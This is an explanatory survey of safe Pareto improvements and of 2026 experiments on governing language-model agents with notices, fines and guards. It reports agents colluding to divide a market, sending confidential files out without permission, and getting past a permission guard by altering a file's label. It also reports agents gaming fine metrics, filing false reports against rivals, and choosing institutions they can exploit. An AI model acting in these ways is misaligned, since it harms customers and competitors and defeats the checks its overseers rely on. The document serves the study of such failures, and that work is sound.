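If a game has several SPIs, the players may disagree about which to adopt. Aliceland would prefer an agreement under which it gets the desert whenever both countries demand it, and Bobbesia would prefer the reverse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for players that are computer programs and can read each other's code. Unlike the parliaments, the people who submit the programs have beliefs, possibly wrong, about what the others will submit.

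In their example, two assistants must agree on one of three slots for their employers' meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, and slot 2 reverses these values. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0.

Each employer may expect the other's assistant to give way and so tell their own to insist on their favourite slot. The assistants then choose different slots and nobody meets. A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions. If the result is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow the original instructions. Here they could agree to move any failed meeting to slot 3, so each employer would get 1 instead of 0.

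An employer might worry that an assistant who is willing to renegotiate looks weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming the players are certain that a program which doesn't end up renegotiating treats a renegotiator exactly as it would treat the renegotiator's original program. Under this assumption, there is always some renegotiating program that a player can use without expecting to do worse.

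Under similar assumptions, players also have no reason to refuse any improvement that leaves them with no more than the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. Here the efficient outcomes are meetings in slot 1 and slot 2, so each employer can count on a payoff of at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general, even if the programs can renegotiate repeatedly. A program would undermine the guarantee if it punished willingness to compromise or if the other program couldn't read it.

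### How often safe improvements exist

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) require no predictions of play, but they are of little use if they rarely apply. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several kinds of SPI on 350,000 random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew each payoff at random between 0 and 1.

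Most of the methods use a *token game*. The players first commit to what they will do for each pair of words they might write down. Each then writes a word, such as "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their words simultaneously. In one version, they can also commit to pay each other. Suppose two players are playing chicken and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Conceding is dominated, so player 2 would never do it by default. In the token game, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 in return.

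| Words | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v has become v/2 + 2.5, so the structure is the same and nobody does worse. The players could have made "both dare" harmless, but that would have changed the structure and perhaps tempted both to dare.

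| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI |
|---|---|
| New goals for representatives, as in the desert example | 6.4% |
| A single outcome or lottery | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
| A token game, with the option of destroying some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments make by far the biggest difference, partly because they can work even in games without dominated actions. But in 33 percent of all the games, token games with payments could make only one of the two players better off. Both could gain in about 13 percent. In 8 percent, both could gain but preferred different improvements, so they would still have had to bargain.

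The results also depend on which actions the agents will certainly avoid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld repeated the test, assuming that agents also avoid any action that is always worse than some lottery over their other actions. The share of games with an SPI rose from 46.3 to 51.6 percent for token games with payments, and from 10.6 to 16.4 percent for token games in which players can destroy payoff.

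Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so these percentages don't show how often an authority will find an SPI in practice. They are better evidence of which kinds of commitment are worth having. The test also assumes that agents play games with the same structure in the same way.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's last proposal would produce an SPI in almost any game whose total payoff can vary, but it needs an outside investor. In chicken without the option to concede, the players can get at most 6 in total, and they lose 18 in total if both dare. They can commit to do something worth 6 whatever they write, and to pay the investor the difference of 24 if both write "dare". They also pay each other whatever is needed to give both their usual payoffs. Before they play, they sell the investor the right to the 24 and split the proceeds. Any positive price leaves both of them better off in every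 case. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, the right is worth 24/36, or about 67 cents if payoffs are in dollars. The investor needs to estimate that probability, but the players don't. The scheme works only if the investor cannot influence what they write.

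## Experiments with rules imposed on AI agents

In 2026, several research groups imposed rules on agents built from large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and recorded how often the agents broke them. The theory of law design assumes that agents obey and that the designer has listed all the relevant actions, and these experiments bear on both assumptions.

A designer can impose a rule in three ways. On the river, the government can notify factory c that it may not dump on day 3, fine it for dumping, or lock its valve that day. For a language model, the notice is text in its prompt, the instructions it reads before it acts. The fine is a deduction from its profit or score, and the lock is a program that blocks the forbidden action.

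A notice works only if the agent understands it and chooses to follow it. A fine works on an agent that cares about its score, if the right events trigger the fine and it outweighs what the agent gains by breaking the rule. A lock works regardless of the agent's goals, as long as it blocks every way of causing the harm.

### Rules that agents were only told

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a notice in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two goods to produce. Firm 1 makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity produced of that good. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper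 good and none of the other, both earn 1,800 a round and customers pay 70 a unit instead of about 63. Earlier experiments had found that language models divide markets like this without being told to and without exchanging messages.

In one version, each firm's prompt included a "constitution" that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their equilibrium levels. Half of the 90 runs without the constitution got the worst score, 4 ("severe" collusion), compared with 44 percent of runs with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the constitution, the average score of Grok-4 Fast improved from 3.20 to 2.40, but that of GPT-5 Mini worsened from 2.93 to 3.60.

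A notice did much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from the POLIS project. An agent must pass a confidential file to a specialist to complete a task. A specialist outside the organisation is worth 10 points, but may not receive the file without approval, and getting approval reduces the value to 9. A specialist inside is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario. The study ran 96 scenarios with four models, or 384 episodes for each kind of rule.

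With no rule, the agents sent the file out without permission in 46 episodes. They never did so when the inside specialist was worth 10, but did so 21 percent of the time when it was worth 2. With a brief rule in the prompt, the number of episodes fell to 27. With a detailed rule, the agents never sent the file out without permission or tried to. The detailed rule specified that a better specialist outside is no excuse and that summarising or reformatting a file doesn't lift the restriction. It also included instructions on what to do instead.

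The POLIS rule was probably easier to follow. An agent can recognise when it is sending a file, but "market division" is a pattern that two firms produce together, and specialising in the cheaper good looks like ordinary business sense. Agents also gave up less by obeying the POLIS rule. An agent that asked for approval gave up one point in ten, while a firm that competed gave up about a fifth of the profit it could make from a divided market.

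Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) described more elaborate institutions to language models in *GT-HARMBENCH*, but didn't build them. They wrote 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions. Each scenario has the structure of one of six standard games, such as the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. In one scenario, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The same model chooses separately for both sides in every scenario.

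Six models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 percent of the time. The researchers then added to the prompt a short description of one of five mechanisms: a message from the other side, a contract, a contract with penalties, a payment or a mediator's recommendation. They wrote each description in four styles, from formal to moralising. The average improvement ranged from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator.

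The mediator's success mostly shows that models follow advice. The added text says that a respected expert recommends a particular action, and the researchers had filled in the action that serves both sides best. A real mediator would have to work out that action and win the trust of both sides.

In chicken, contracts raised crashes from 6 to 38 percent. Each driver was told in the prompt that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve. The best reply to a driver who is certain to swerve is to go straight, so both drivers often went straight. Messages also raised crashes, to 26 percent. Contracts that actually bound both drivers to swerve would have prevented every crash, but these existed only in the prompt.

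### Rules backed by penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tried fines. After each round, a program checked the firms' output for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit (at least 200), and could finally suspend it. Firms that diversified could regain good standing. The researchers set these rules in advance in a public "governance graph", which lists the statuses a firm can have and what moves it from one to another. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) set out the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, arguing that training and instructions aren't enough to control capable agents, so designers should also change the payoffs agents face while running.

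| | Runs with severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Notice only | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Warnings and fines | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The average score fell for all three models and for all three pairings of different models. We would expect this from the sanction condition, since even the lowest fine takes 630 from a profit of 1,800, and dividing the market gains a firm only about 356 a round. But the threat alone was rarely enough. The program warned or fined a firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and it imposed 427 fines in total.

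In this version, the firms also got a notice of their current status every round, and those in trouble got advice to diversify. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement was due to the fines.

A more serious problem is that the program fined firms using the same measures the researchers used to score the runs. A firm could avoid fines and score well by making some of each good while still producing too little overall. The reported results cover specialisation, concentration and profit, but not the prices customers paid.

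The scores can't establish that the firms were colluding in the first place, either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that an index of outcomes can't distinguish a cartel whose members punish defectors from an artefact that resembles one. It proposes forcing one agent to deviate and observing how the others respond. Without such a test, it remains possible that each firm settled on the good it makes more cheaply.

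Fines also depend on who reports the violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents compete in simulations of social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing in a shared lake. Any agent can report another, and in the simplest version a single report removes the accused agent. The researchers made half of the agents behave badly, in some runs by training them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks.

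Those agents began to file false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In marketing and chatbot services, the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as misbehaving ones. This is close to the case where inspectors are as likely to fine the innocent as the guilty, so no fine is large enough to deter violations. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, perhaps because a neighbour who overfishes leaves less for everyone else.

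Ye and Steinhardt got better results by keeping a record of each agent's reliability and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best design removed half as many well-behaved agents as the simple design while catching the same share of misbehaving ones.

Penalties can also create new dangers if they fall on the wrong agent. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, kept the models, goals and resources fixed and changed only the rule about who suffers when a group fails. Three agents hold a total of 12 units and must together contribute a required amount within three rounds. Four of the rules eliminate one agent after a failed round: the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random or one chosen by vote. The fifth eliminates nobody until the end, and then everybody if the group is still short. Chen tested all five rules with seven models and 228 combinations of holdings and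 targets, for a total of 33,924 games.

The choice of rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Waiting until the end was safest for six models, but eliminating the richest agent was safer for Gemini 3 Pro, even though that rule was the most dangerous for four other models.

Eliminating the poorest agent when the group failed gave the others a reason to let it fail. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and need to contribute 10. The two richer agents could contribute all 10, but if nobody contributes in the first round, only the poorest agent is eliminated. A poorest agent was eliminated in 30 to 87 percent of games, depending on the model. A fine for an agent's own violation doesn't have this flaw, because no agent can shift its fine to another.

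Some of the effect came from the wording. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, Chen deleted the sentence that named the poorest agent as the one to lose, but didn't change what happened after a failure. The share of games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81 to 22 percent. In three-round games without the sentence, the share was 65 percent, because the agents could work out the hidden rule from the first elimination.

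Agents may also avoid penalties by choosing an institution without them. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models chose between an institution that punished free riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the punishing institution and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length joined the other and exploited it.

### Actions made unavailable

The POLIS study also tested two guards, programs that check each action before it takes effect. If a guard refuses an action, the agent stays in control and can try something else. The "local" guard checks the permission currently shown on the file. The "provenance" guard checks the file's original permission and anything that has legitimately changed it since, such as an approval.

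| Rule | Files sent out without permission | Tasks completed properly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 384 | 332 of 384 |
| Brief notice | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed notice | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed notice plus the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Local guard | 22 | 358 |
| Provenance guard | 0 | 367 |

All 22 of the local guard's failures came from the 96 episodes in which an ordinary change to a file could alter the permission shown on it without lifting the original restriction. The guard allowed the change, and it allowed agents to send a file marked as shareable, but together these steps gave confidential material to an outsider. The provenance guard let no violations through in the same episodes because it tracked where the restriction came from.

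In terms of law design, the authority had described an action too loosely. "Sending a file marked as shareable" covered both files that the agent could share and files that only appeared shareable. Abdullah X built this gap into the local guard on purpose, and the experiment tested whether models would use it when nobody had suggested it. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models committed none.

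Agents given the detailed notice learned that changing a file doesn't lift the restriction, while agents under the local guard learned only which permission it checked. The table therefore doesn't show that a notice is safer than a guard. A fair comparison would give both groups the same information.

The table also shows zero violations under both the detailed notice and the provenance guard, but for different reasons. Under the detailed notice, no agent tried to break the rule, though with 384 episodes the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 1 percent. Under the provenance guard, agents tried in 51 episodes and the guard stopped them every time. They then completed the task properly in 44 of these. In a separate test with reworded tasks, agents broke the rule in 1.7 percent of episodes under the notice and in none under the guard.

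A rule enforced by the environment can hold even when the agents' judgement is poor. In *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026), agents live in a simulated mining settlement where a central ledger checks every attempted action against the state of the world and refuses invalid ones. The researchers replaced the agents' decision-making software with a language model, wiped agents' memories mid-task and, in another test, gave them false information. Agents that trusted the false information wasted about 900 actions per run, but the ledger never accepted an invalid action, duplicate work or a false claim that a job was finished. The researchers note that they didn't test a capable agent trying to get around the ledger.

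Even a lock can affect behaviour through the information it gives agents. In another POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the system cut any request above 30 to 30. Agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 512 cases when this cap was hidden, and in 23 when they could see it. Adding a sentence that asked them to request only what they needed reduced this to zero.

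### What the experiments test

None of these experiments tests the theorems, because no experiment could refute a proof. An experiment can show whether a particular set of agents obeys and whether a particular list of actions is complete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that agents disobeyed a notice, and the POLIS study found a gap in what the local guard checked. In both cases a condition of the theorems failed, so their guarantees did not apply.

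The theory of incentives is more vulnerable to error, because applying it requires knowing how agents respond to payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma stories that Cobben and colleagues wrote, Claude 4.5 Opus chose cooperation for both sides 98 percent of the time. When they gave it only the payoffs from the same games, it almost never did. Adding the payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect, reducing the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points across 14 models.

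Safe Pareto improvements rely on the assumption that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, and this counts against it. Some of the scenarios are versions of battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different options. No action is dominated, so the assumption should apply. Yet Claude 4.5 Opus coordinated in 68 percent of the stories and only about 11 percent of the games presented without a story. One can reply, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do, that the story is part of the game. But then a designer can't work out from the payoffs alone how a model will respond to a fine.

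In games where the players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the list of options reduced success by about 10 points on average. Such effects cannot make an agent take a locked action, though wording can still influence which of the remaining actions it chooses.

The simulations are also very small. In the main POLIS experiment, only one language model acts in each episode, and it can take at most six actions. The responses for all 5,280 episodes of the full study cost about three dollars. The models in *GT-HARMBENCH* make a single choice for someone else, and Chen's agents can do little except contribute and vote. An agent that can write code and use the internet has many more possible actions, so it is much harder for a designer to list them all. Success in a simulation with a short, fixed list of actions is therefore weak evidence that a real system's list is complete.

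Most of the models in these tests were old by late 2026. By that December, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at least a generation newer than any of those companies' models tested here. The simulated firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of Chen's seven models was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Providers had withdrawn two of the fifteen models in *GT-HARMBENCH* before the researchers could repeat their runs.

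Newer models may follow notices better, but there is little evidence for predicting whether they will. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how often it reached the best joint outcome. More capable models may also be better at finding ways around a lock. When the POLIS study repeated its hardest scenarios with three more expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past the local guard in 25 percent of episodes. GPT-4.1 Mini, a cheaper model, never did in the main experiment. The provenance guard stopped all three of the more expensive models.
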